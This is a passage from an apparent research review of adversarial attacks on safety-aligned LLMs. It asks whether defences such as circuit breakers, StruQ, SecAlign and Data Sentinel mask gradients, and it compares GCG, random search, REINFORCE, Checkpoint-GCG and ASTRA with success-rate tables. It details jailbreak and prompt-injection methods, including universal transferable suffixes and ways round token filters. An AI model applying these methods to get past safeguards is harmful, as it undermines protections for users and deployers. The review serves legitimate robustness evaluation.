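Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, jailbroke safety-aligned models without using gradients. They wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the model, and added a suffix. They then randomly changed the suffix to raise the log-probability of a compliant token such as "Sure". Each search ran for up to 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts.

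With GPT-4 as the judge, this approach succeeded on 100% of requests to Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini, Nemotron-4-340B and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2-Chat. All of these models are now old. Some of the GCG figures used for comparison came from tests with different requests and judges, so the comparison between the two attacks is approximate.

R2D2's developers adversarially trained the model against GCG, which succeeded on it 6% of the time. Random search succeeded 12% of the time with the original template and 100% with a different one. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the text around the suffix rather than from abandoning gradients. A fair test of masking would also run GCG with the new template.

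Random search also differs from trying random strings because it uses a score to guide its changes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* includes a baseline that fills the suffix with random tokens once and never checks the loss. This baseline did much worse than a version of GCG with predicted gradients in every setting where that version of GCG worked at all. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on these models, so its score must have responded to whole-token changes, whatever the gradient looked like.

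### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

By October 2025, researchers had extended this approach to a wide range of defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 of them, some built to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. They used four kinds of search:

- a gradient attack, GCG;
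- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks, sees the replies and scores, and learns from them;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
- a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero.

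| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary search | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Evolutionary search | 71% |
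| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradient attack | 96% |

This is strong evidence against the original claims of robustness, but weak evidence of masking. Nasr and colleagues used their gradient attack only on RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. If RPO had masked the model's gradients, the gradient attack should have done much worse. They made no such comparison for the other 11 defences. For instance, the earlier 2% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign came from a fixed set of attack strings, so the rise to 96% reflects the change from fixed strings to a search.

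The results for Data Sentinel come closer to the pattern that would suggest masking. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers had tested it against GCG and reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. Nasr and colleagues print an example of a successful attack, a long passage of ordinary English that redefines the model's task. GCG changes one token at a time in a short suffix, so it would be unlikely to find such a passage even with perfect gradients.

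At first, the proposals in this attack all scored about equally low. Midway through training, a few got partly past the defence, and the attacker then refined them rapidly. An attacker searching a flat region with a steep edge would see much the same pattern, although here the scores of whole passages were flat and nobody measured a gradient.

Gradient-free attacks can face flat scores too. Nasr and colleagues found that telling their evolutionary search only whether an attempt had succeeded or failed didn't show whether it was making progress, and that log-probabilities weren't useful either. They instead gave it the target's written replies and a score from 1 to 10 from another language model. This richer feedback may explain part of the attack's advantage. Even so, on a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded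 every time.

### Replacing the gradient with chance

Of these studies, only *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) isolates the effect of the gradient. It compares GCG with and without its gradient, keeping everything else the same. The target was Qwen3-4B, acting as an agent with access to simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. The attacker placed an instruction, surrounded by 30 adjustable tokens, in text that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if an automatic check found that the agent had carried out the instruction.

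The standard version used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, while the other version chose replacements at random. On the messaging and office tasks, the gradient version succeeded about 25% of the time and the random version about 33%. Given four attempts at each task, the gradient version succeeded at least once on about 50% of tasks and the random version on about 67%.

Hofer and colleagues describe the two versions as comparable, and the differences may well be due to chance. But if the gradient had been informative, the random version should have done clearly worse. They suggest the loss is too irregular for local gradients to help much with this kind of attack, and they cite an earlier method, RAILS, that used only random local search and matched gradient-based jailbreaks.

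Masking would produce this pattern, but so would correct gradients that poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole token. *ADAPT* found a similarly uninformative shortlist in a task unrelated to refusals. Repeating the comparison on the base model would help separate the two explanations.

Hofer and colleagues also tried TAP, an attack in which one language model writes injections, another scores them, and the search continues from the best. With an injection designed to work across many tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. This advantage depended on using GPT-5 as the writer. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. A capable writer model can use learned information about persuasion and authority that isn't available to a gradient-guided search over 30 tokens.

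### Budgets and search spaces

Gradient-free attacks do not always have larger budgets, even when they run more iterations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives a random baseline 500 iterations and GCG only 10, because a random iteration takes much less compute. But each GCG iteration tests 128 candidates, so GCG tries 1,280 suffixes in total, more than the random baseline. The table lists iterations multiplied by candidates per iteration for several attacks.

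| Attack | Candidates tested in one full run | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 256,000 | 500 |
| Random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Up to 100,000, including restarts | None |
| Gradient version by Hofer and colleagues | 204,800 | 800 |
| Random version by Hofer and colleagues | 204,800 | None |
| GCG in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* | 1,280 | 10 |
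| Random baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* | 500 | None |

By this count, the random search that reached 100% on Llama-2-Chat used less than half the budget of GCG's original settings. A larger budget is therefore unlikely to be the reason it succeeded, though its hand-written template is still a good explanation.

The count also gives a baseline for the brute-force test. If one sequence in a million works, 256,000 independent random guesses will find a solution about 23% of the time. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases when it had no extra tokens. Unless its budget was much smaller than 256,000 guesses, its gradients were no better than random guessing.

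Hofer and colleagues show that the search space matters a lot even when the attack uses gradients throughout. On the office tasks, GCG succeeded about 3% of the time when all 30 adjustable tokens came after the instruction, and about 14% of the time when the same number were split between the front and the back. An experimenter who had tried only suffixes might have concluded that the gradients were useless or that the model was robust, when the main problem was token placement.

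### Larger models and limited compute

Several recent results appear to show that larger models resist suffix attacks. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three safety-trained models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The success rate was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the loss landscape becomes more complex as models grow, which makes good suffixes harder to find.

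The three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an attack that aims for a compliant opening may target the wrong part of the output. To limit compute, Tan and colleagues tested 100 candidates in each of 200 steps, for a total of 20,000 per run, or about 8% of GCG's original budget.

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, avoided the first problem by comparing models from a single family, Gemma 3. Their attack, Soft-GCG, fills each suffix position with a weighted mixture of all the token embeddings. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. After 500 steps, the success rate was 57.7% on the model with one billion parameters, 33.6% on the 4B model and zero on the 12B model. (It was 100% on the smallest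 model, with 270 million parameters, but that model had become incoherent.)

Cakar and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This rule can greatly overcount successes. In their separate tests on Llama-2-7B, standard GCG had a success rate of 76% under this rule but zero under two classifiers for harmful content. The figures for the smaller Gemma models are therefore doubtful, but the zero for the 12B model is more striking because the rule is so lenient.

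They speculate that larger models represent refusal in a more distributed way. They also note that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search unusually hard. The large vocabulary probably lowers the success rate at every size, but all the Gemma 3 models share it, so it can't explain the decline by itself. They did not try longer runs or longer suffixes on the larger models, partly because they lacked compute and partly because of safety concerns. In their tests on Llama-2, 2,000 steps had given more consistent results than 500.

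Soft-GCG can also make its own gradient vanish. It uses a softmax to turn the weights into a mixture, and lowers the softmax temperature as the search proceeds. Once one token dominates, the softmax saturates and the loss hardly responds to the weights, even if the model's input gradient is informative.

Making harmful suffixes modestly rarer could produce a similar decline. Suppose an attacker makes 256,000 independent guesses. The attacker succeeds 92% of the time if one suffix in 100,000 works, 23% if one in a million works, and 2.5% if one in ten million works. Real attacks don't guess independently, but the same reasoning applies. The success rate at a fixed budget can be near zero even when many suffixes work, because one in ten million is still an enormous number of suffixes when there are 20 positions to fill from a vocabulary of 262,000.

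Hofer and colleagues provide direct evidence that such suffixes can exist for large models. They took injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B and tried them, unchanged, on bigger models. Those designed for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on the original model, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B and 24.4% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They had selected injections that worked on the small model, so these rates don't measure how common successful injections are. But an attack that found no successful injections on the larger models would have missed these.

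The injections mostly failed outside the Qwen family, with success rates below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that those models are robust to such injections, because only their developers can run GCG on them directly. TAP, which needs only a model's replies, succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5.

An easy next step would be to run random search on Gemma 3 12B with the same suffix length, requests and judge. If it succeeded, that would prove that Soft-GCG's score of zero was due to a failure of the attack. If it also failed, the model might be robust to suffixes of that length, or both attacks might have stopped too soon.

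## Defences that looked robust until the attack was changed

A low attack success rate is easier to interpret once someone has attacked the same model in a different way. Researchers have done this several times for circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text, and for StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. The new attacks often succeeded where the old ones had failed. But the new tests also changed the target text, the starting point or the way successes were counted, and most of the improvement can be explained without gradient masking.

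### Circuit breakers under an embedding-space attack

Andy Zou and others introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from those of the original model, while its activations on ordinary conversations stay close to the originals. Even if an attacker gets the model past its refusal, its harmful answer should become incoherent.

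In the original evaluation, an embedding-space attack with no limit on how far it could move the vectors succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to the defended Mistral-7B and 9.6% of requests to the defended Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these figures because unlimited attacks on continuous inputs usually reach a 100% success rate in other fields. They repeated the attack with three changes.

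The original attack used plain gradient descent, which moves each coordinate by the learning rate times the gradient. Schwinn and Geisler kept the learning rate but used only the gradient's sign. They also replaced the starting input, a row of "x" tokens, with a plain-English request to comply. They generated a reply after every five steps, for a total of 20 replies per harmful request, and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. To classify the replies, they used a model from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and scoring tools.

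| Attack on the defended model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

Slightly more than half of the total increase came from generating more replies, which doesn't depend on the quality of the gradients. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, 20 replies would include at least one harmful answer about 99% of the time. Real replies to the same request aren't independent, but the example shows how much the success rate can rise when a single harmful reply counts as a success. That rule is reasonable for an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware and can keep whichever reply they like.

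Generating 20 replies also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample and found one reply that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, though other replies to the same request were harmful. They also found that three of 20 replies the judge had labelled harmless were harmful, so the judge probably didn't inflate the result.

The other half of the increase came from the new optimiser and starting point together. Schwinn and Geisler don't report results for either change alone.

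The new optimiser could have overcome a simple form of masking. Suppose one component of the gradient and the learning rate are both 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves that coordinate by 0.000001, while the sign-based method moves it by 0.001. If circuit breakers had shrunk the gradients without changing their signs, switching to the sign-based method would have restored the attack. But a badly tuned learning rate causes the same problem in a model with no defence. Schwinn and Geisler found that the original attack was very sensitive to the learning rate, but they didn't measure the gradients. Comparing gradient lengths in the defended and original models would help separate the two explanations.

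The old starting point caused a different problem. The attack got the models to produce the target opening, but they then produced more "x" tokens. The gradients had led the search to its target, but reaching that target was not enough to make the models give a harmful answer. The new starting text may also have helped by asking the model to comply. Testing that text without optimisation would show how much it helped.

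The attack also succeeded every time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and another version of Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The 100% success rate disproves the claim that the defended models resist embedding-space attacks, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers are useless, because the attack is too strong to reveal differences in robustness between models.

Schwinn and Geisler themselves call this kind of access unrealistic for proprietary models, though they say the attack can still test claims of high robustness. However, the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues got past circuit breakers using only text.

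Another reply is that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks harder to carry out. If an attacker needs four times as many GCG runs for each success, fewer attackers will succeed. This is a fair point, but supporting it requires measuring how much work each success takes, and a low success rate for one badly tuned attack doesn't show that.

### Rewarding harmful answers instead of a chosen opening

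The "x" tokens are one example of a wider problem with the affirmative-target loss. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case in which GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, only for the model to continue with a harmless answer. They therefore search for a prompt $\tilde{x}$ that maximises the expected harmfulness of the whole reply:

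$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\,[R(y)],$$

where $y$ is a reply and $R(y)$ is a score between 0 and 1 from HarmBench's judge. The attacker can't differentiate through the random choice of tokens, but REINFORCE, a standard formula from reinforcement learning, gives the gradient without doing so:

$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)\, \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})].$$

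The method also subtracts the average score of the other replies in the sample from each reply's score, so the search raises the probability of replies that are more harmful than the others and lowers the probability of less harmful ones. The old objective is a special case in which the sample contains only the chosen opening, with a reward of 1.

At each step, the attack uses up to four replies: one that begins with the chosen opening, one sampled at random, the greedy reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. In tests on Llama 3 8B without circuit breakers, adding the most likely harmful reply to the randomly sampled one raised the success rate from 34% to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%.

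Geisler and colleagues then ran GCG with each objective on Llama 3 8B, both with and without circuit breakers. The table gives success rates for replies of up to 512 tokens.

| Model | Chosen opening | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with earlier harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% | 50% of a subset |

For the last column, Geisler and colleagues replaced the chosen opening with a harmful reply they had already obtained from the undefended model. They could do this only for requests on which that earlier attack had succeeded, which is why the paper marks the 50% with an asterisk. The abstract's increase from 2% to 50% therefore compares different sets of requests. On the full set of 200, the increase was from 2% to 23%. If the subset is the 73% of requests on which REINFORCE had succeeded against the undefended model,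 half of it is a little over 36% of all requests.

(When the replies were cut to 128 tokens, the three success rates on the defended model were 1%, 21% and 46%. The search itself looked at no more than 128 tokens, so its results held up on longer replies.)

The same judge guided the search and scored the final answers, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random sample of answers, although the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies.

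Several other tests suggest that a fixed opening is a poor target. When Geisler and colleagues took their openings from AdvPrefix, a method that chooses openings to suit the model, GCG with the old objective had a 14% success rate on the defended model. Confirm Labs, a research group, tried openings by hand for a single request, and the fourth worked. Because the opening was chosen for that one request, the result is weak evidence of the average success rate. A developer could train against the new opening, but there are very many others. Confirm Labs also found that the defended Llama model refused many more requests that merely sound harmful, so some of its resistance may come from a greater readiness to refuse.

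REINFORCE changes the gradient as well as the target, so its success doesn't rule out masking. But it also doubled the attack success rate on Llama 3 without circuit breakers, so the old objective was already weakening attacks on that model.

Geisler and colleagues also tested that undefended model by separately varying the objective GCG uses to propose token replacements and the one it uses to choose between them. Random proposals did worst with either selection objective, so the gradients helped somewhat. But random proposals selected with REINFORCE did much better than ordinary GCG, so how the attack scored its candidates mattered more than the gradient. They don't report this comparison for the version with circuit breakers, whose gradients might be less useful.

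In one of their runs on the undefended model, a randomly sampled reply was harmful at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17, while the probability of the chosen opening rose only slightly and later fell again. An attacker watching only the old affirmative-target loss would have seen little progress as the model went from refusing to complying, even though nothing was wrong with the gradient.

A badly chosen target is the best-supported explanation for why early attacks on circuit breakers failed. An under-tuned optimiser probably contributed to the original embedding-space result, where gradient masking also remains possible.

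### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ reserves special tokens to separate the user's instruction from the data the model should work on, and filters these tokens out of incoming data so that an attacker can't forge them. It also fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign uses the same separation but trains with direct preference optimisation, teaching the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the injected one.

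The developers tested both defences with GCG. In the data, the attacker hid an instruction to print one fixed word, followed by 20 tokens that GCG adjusted using an affirmative-target loss with that word as the target. The attack succeeded if the reply began with the word. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the developers reported success rates of 4% against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign.

Part of this apparent robustness came from a mistake in the test. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that the original code computed the attack's loss with one prompt template and tested the result with another. A suffix fitted to one template may well fail in another, since adding a single space was enough to change Vicuna's behaviour.

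Two other groups ran ordinary GCG on the same defences. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) kept the injected instruction to print a fixed word. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that one injected instruction is too narrow a test, and used many tasks instead. The table compares the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

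| Test of ordinary GCG | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, with mismatched templates | 4% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, one fixed word | 26% or 42% | 6% |
| Pandya and colleagues, one fixed word | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Jia and colleagues, seven kinds of language task | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Jia and colleagues, multiple-choice questions | 0.88 | 0.72 |

(Yang and colleagues give two figures for what appears to be the same test of StruQ. Jia and colleagues report the average score on the injected task, using each task's own measure, so their figures aren't strictly success rates.)

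All five tests used GCG, yet the results for SecAlign range from 0 to 0.72, so the gradients can't have been useless in every case. The scores of 0.80 and above for StruQ are also hard to reconcile with masking strong enough to defeat GCG. The models differed because Yang and colleagues trained their own copies, while the others used the developers' copies. The tests were also small. Jia and colleagues, for example, ran GCG on 50 language tasks and 25 multiple-choice questions.

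The multiple-choice result may exaggerate the defence's weakness. The model normally answers such a question with one of a few options, so the attacker may only need to switch it from one option to another. Getting a model to print an unrelated word in the middle of a different task is harder. The answer could also change because the model was confused about the user's question, even if it never followed the injected one.

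Jia and colleagues also adapted the attack to the defences' filter, which removes the special separator tokens, by replacing those tokens with the permitted ones whose embeddings were closest. With these substitutes, GCG's score rose to 1.00 against StruQ on both sets of tasks, and to 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. A handwritten attack never scored above 0.16 against either defence, with or without the substitutes, so most of the success came from GCG's search.

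### Carrying a suffix through training

Yang and colleagues found a much better starting point for attacking SecAlign. Developers can save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, as they fine-tune it. The early checkpoints are nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model, and the later ones are increasingly resistant. The attack, Checkpoint-GCG, first finds a suffix that works on the undefended model. It then tries that suffix on the next checkpoint, uses GCG to revise it if it no longer works, and repeats this for each checkpoint up to the final model.

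Write $\theta_i$ for the weights at checkpoint $i$, $p$ for the prompt with its injected instruction and $y^*$ for the word the attacker wants. At each checkpoint, the attack searches for a suffix $s_i$ that maximises

$$\log P_{\theta_i}(y^* \mid p, s),$$

starting from $s_{i-1}$ instead of the usual row of exclamation marks. For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues also let ordinary GCG run on the final model for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had taken over all the checkpoints.

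| Defended model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The equal-step column shows that extra computation explains little of the improvement against SecAlign. The loss and search procedure were also the same, which leaves the path through the checkpoints as the explanation. The improvement also extended beyond the fixed word. Across 20 different injected instructions against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same number of steps.

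An invented example in one dimension shows why the path could matter so much. Suppose the loss at position $d$ is

$$L_w(d) = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-3)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

which has a single dip at $d = 3$. Training narrows the dip from $w = 2$ to $w = 0.5$, and the attack normally starts at $d = 0$. The slope there is −0.24 before training and about −0.0000002 afterwards. If the loss also has small ripples with slopes of up to 0.01, the ripples will determine the direction of the search after training. An attacker who was already in the dip has a much easier task. If training moves the dip by 0.2, the slope at the attacker's position is about 0.74 and points back to the bottom.

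Checkpoint-GCG succeeded more often when it used more checkpoints. In tests on 20 prompts against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, its success rate was 20% with 5 checkpoints, 50% with 19, 90% with 29 and 100% with 64. With larger gaps between checkpoints, the suffix from one checkpoint was presumably more likely to fall outside the region from which GCG could repair it at the next.

In the invented example, the gradient at the usual starting point and the exact loss values near it are both uninformative, although a solution exists elsewhere. This looks like masking, but a gradient-free search that makes small changes would fail too. Yang and colleagues tested this with BEAST, a gradient-free attack that keeps several promising suffixes and changes one token at a time. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, BEAST never succeeded in 20 attempts on the final model, but it succeeded 80% of the time when they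 carried its suffixes through the checkpoints.

BEAST's failure is better evidence for a poor starting point than for masking, though GCG's gradients could also have been bad. The failure is evidence only about searches that make small changes to a suffix. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues, which rewrites whole passages, succeeded against a later version of SecAlign.

A better starting point is hard to find without the checkpoints. On the same defended model, ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time whether it started from exclamation marks, random tokens or repeated copies of the desired word. Starting from a suffix that had worked for another prompt raised the rate to 16%. Yang and colleagues also tried three published improvements to GCG's search. The best, which changes several tokens at once, also reached 16%.

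### Whether the vulnerability depends on the checkpoints

Checkpoint-GCG assumes access to a developer's checkpoints, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have. The attack uses the checkpoints only to find the suffix, which then works on the final model without them.

A universal suffix is meant to work on many prompts. Yang and colleagues optimised one on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 75.3% of the new prompts, while the suffix from ordinary GCG succeeded on none. The model was therefore vulnerable on most prompts to a single 20-token suffix, which a search with thousands of steps had failed to find.

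The suffix also worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with an improved version of the defence. It succeeded 63.9% of the time without adjustment, and 78.3% of the time on unseen prompts after five GCG steps on the new model. Ordinary GCG had a 0% success rate after 5,000 steps. Suffixes from the Mistral and Qwen models didn't transfer, so an attacker would need a closely related model.

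An attacker with the weights of both the undefended and defended models can also make substitute checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. With 51 blends, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts and took an average of 1,205 steps.

Checkpoint-GCG's advantage over ordinary GCG was smaller for jailbreaks, so its larger gains against SecAlign shouldn't be taken as typical of refusal training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests and then attacked it with a suffix of only five tokens. The model replied without a stock refusal phrase 56% of the time under ordinary GCG and 68% under Checkpoint-GCG. On a stricter measure, which scores how fully the reply answers the harmful request, ordinary GCG scored 0.34 and Checkpoint-GCG 0.50. They gave ordinary GCG 500 steps in this test, fewer than Checkpoint-GCG, so some of the difference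 may come from Checkpoint-GCG's larger budget.

### Changing the loss to attention

Yang and colleagues noticed that suffixes from successive checkpoints gradually moved the final model's attention from the user's instruction to the injected one. Most of this shift came from suffixes found between checkpoints 10 and 50, where the attack also took most of its steps. Pandya and colleagues designed an attack, ASTRA, that aims directly at such a shift and needs the model's weights but no checkpoints.

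A language model contains many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens. For one head, the attention loss is

$$L_{\text{att}} = 1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_{nj},$$

where $J$ is the set of tokens in the injected instruction and $A_{nj}$ is the attention that the last token, $n$, gives to token $j$. The loss is zero when all the attention goes to the injected instruction. ASTRA adds up the losses of the heads that most affect the probability of the desired word, and ignores the least influential 75%. It spends 350 steps lowering this loss with GCG's usual procedure, then 150 steps on the ordinary target loss.

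Pandya and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for the same 500 steps, with the same number of candidates, starting tokens and token positions. The table shows the results against SecAlign on 40 prompts.

| Adjustable tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 5 + 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
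| 10 + 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 15 + 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better in every row, although the smallest difference, 8 successes against 5, could easily be due to chance. Both attacks had the same budget of steps, but ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of model runs.

GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B also rose, from 12.5% to 32.5%, when the attack was given five extra tokens. Those tokens came before the injected instruction, while the original 20 came after it, so the change in position may have mattered more than the change in number. Either way, the developers' test had restricted the attacker in a way that a real attacker could ignore.

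ASTRA uses gradients at every stage, so its success is evidence that at least some gradients in these models are useful. The attention loss is flat when a head's softmax is saturated, so the heads that mattered can't all have been completely saturated for the whole search.

The results for StruQ are harder to interpret. Ordinary GCG broke 23 of 40 cases on Llama-3-8B and 28 of 40 on Mistral-7B. Pandya and colleagues then ran ASTRA only on the cases where GCG had failed, and it broke 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama and 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral. A second run of GCG from a new random start might have broken some of these too.

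### How much the re-tests reveal about gradients

None of the five studies reports the size of input gradients in both a defended model and its undefended counterpart. Schwinn and Geisler report no gradient measurements, and neither do Jia and colleagues. Yang and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the weights during training, to decide which checkpoints to use. Pandya and colleagues measured how strongly the desired word's probability depends on each attention head, and found that only a few heads in the SecAlign models had much influence. Those gradients are taken inside the network rather than at the input, and without the same measurement on the undefended models, they don't show what the defence changed.

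Pandya and colleagues tested whether input gradients help GCG. They attacked 50 prompts with the usual gradient-based proposals and again with random ones, keeping the starting tokens, the number of steps and the number of candidates the same. Averaged over several runs per prompt, the gradient version's best loss was only 0.2 lower, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across prompts. They conclude that the target loss gives GCG little useful guidance.

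With 50 prompts, that average is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction. The result rules out a large benefit from the gradient, but the gradient could have made the loss slightly worse or improved it by as much as 0.9, which would make the desired word about two and a half times as likely.

This agrees with Hofer and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B but differs from Geisler and colleagues' result on Llama 3, where gradient-based proposals did better than random ones. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Geisler and colleagues measured jailbreaking success while Pandya and colleagues measured the loss for a prompt injection. Pandya and colleagues also don't name the model they used or report the same comparison on an undefended model, so the defence may not be responsible for the gradient's weak guidance.

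The checkpoints that Yang and colleagues used would allow a more informative test. At each one, an experimenter could compare gradient-based proposals with random ones, starting once from the usual exclamation marks and once from the suffix carried over from the previous checkpoint. If the defence causes masking, the gradient's advantage should shrink as training proceeds, even when random proposals still find improvements. If both kinds of proposal fail from the exclamation marks but succeed from the carried-over suffix, the starting point is the main obstacle.

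## How masked gradients affect adversarial training and gradient-based detectors

Like attackers, developers use input gradients to generate attacks, which they then use for adversarial training. Some detectors also use gradients to identify jailbreak prompts. A misleading gradient does the most damage in adversarial training, because the model learns only from the attacks that the gradient helps to find.

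### The feedback problem

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a training objective whose central part is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $y$ is a harmful reply to the prompt $x$, $r$ is a refusal and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes to the embeddings. The inner step looks for the change that most favours the harmful reply, and the outer step trains the model to refuse even then.

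Nobody can find the exact maximum in a large network, so developers use the best change that some attack finds, $\delta_A$. Write $\ell$ for the loss in the brackets and $s$ for the attack's shortfall:

$$\ell(x+\delta_A) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(x+\delta) - s, \qquad s \ge 0 .$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, either by reducing the worst case, which makes the model safer, or by increasing $s$, which only weakens the attack. Suppose the worst case is 5 and the attack finds 4.8. If training reduces the worst case to 0.5, the measured loss is at most 0.5. If a saturated gate instead stops the attack at 0.5, the measured loss is also 0.5, but the worst case is still 5.

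Training code usually treats the attack's perturbation $\delta_A$ as a constant when it updates the weights, so the updates don't directly optimize for masking the gradient. But once the weights reach a state in which the attack fails, the measured loss is low and further training does little to change them. Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers is an example.

Embedding attacks on language models have some protection against gradient masking. They usually take several steps, and they raise the probability of a chosen harmful reply, so a saturated softmax at the output shouldn't stop them, although a saturated gate inside the network or a bad starting point still could.

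Giving more weight to difficult examples could make the problem worse. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, which leaves the inner attack unchanged but weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the loss the attack finds and $\tau$ changes during training. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and the attack finds a loss of 2 on one prompt, while masking stops the attack at 0 on another whose worst-case loss is 5. The first prompt gets 88% of the weight and the more dangerous one gets 12%. In practice, WARDEN often helped. On Mistral-7B, adding it to one training method reduced the average success rate of four kinds of text attack from 44.1% to 20.6%, although the test had only 40 harmful requests.

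### Training on text, embeddings and activations

The most direct approach is to train on text attacks, as the developers of R2D2 did with GCG. Random search with a different template later broke that model every time. Text attacks are also slow to generate. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate that the fastest gradient-based attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, their 19,157 examples would take about 13 days on one GPU.

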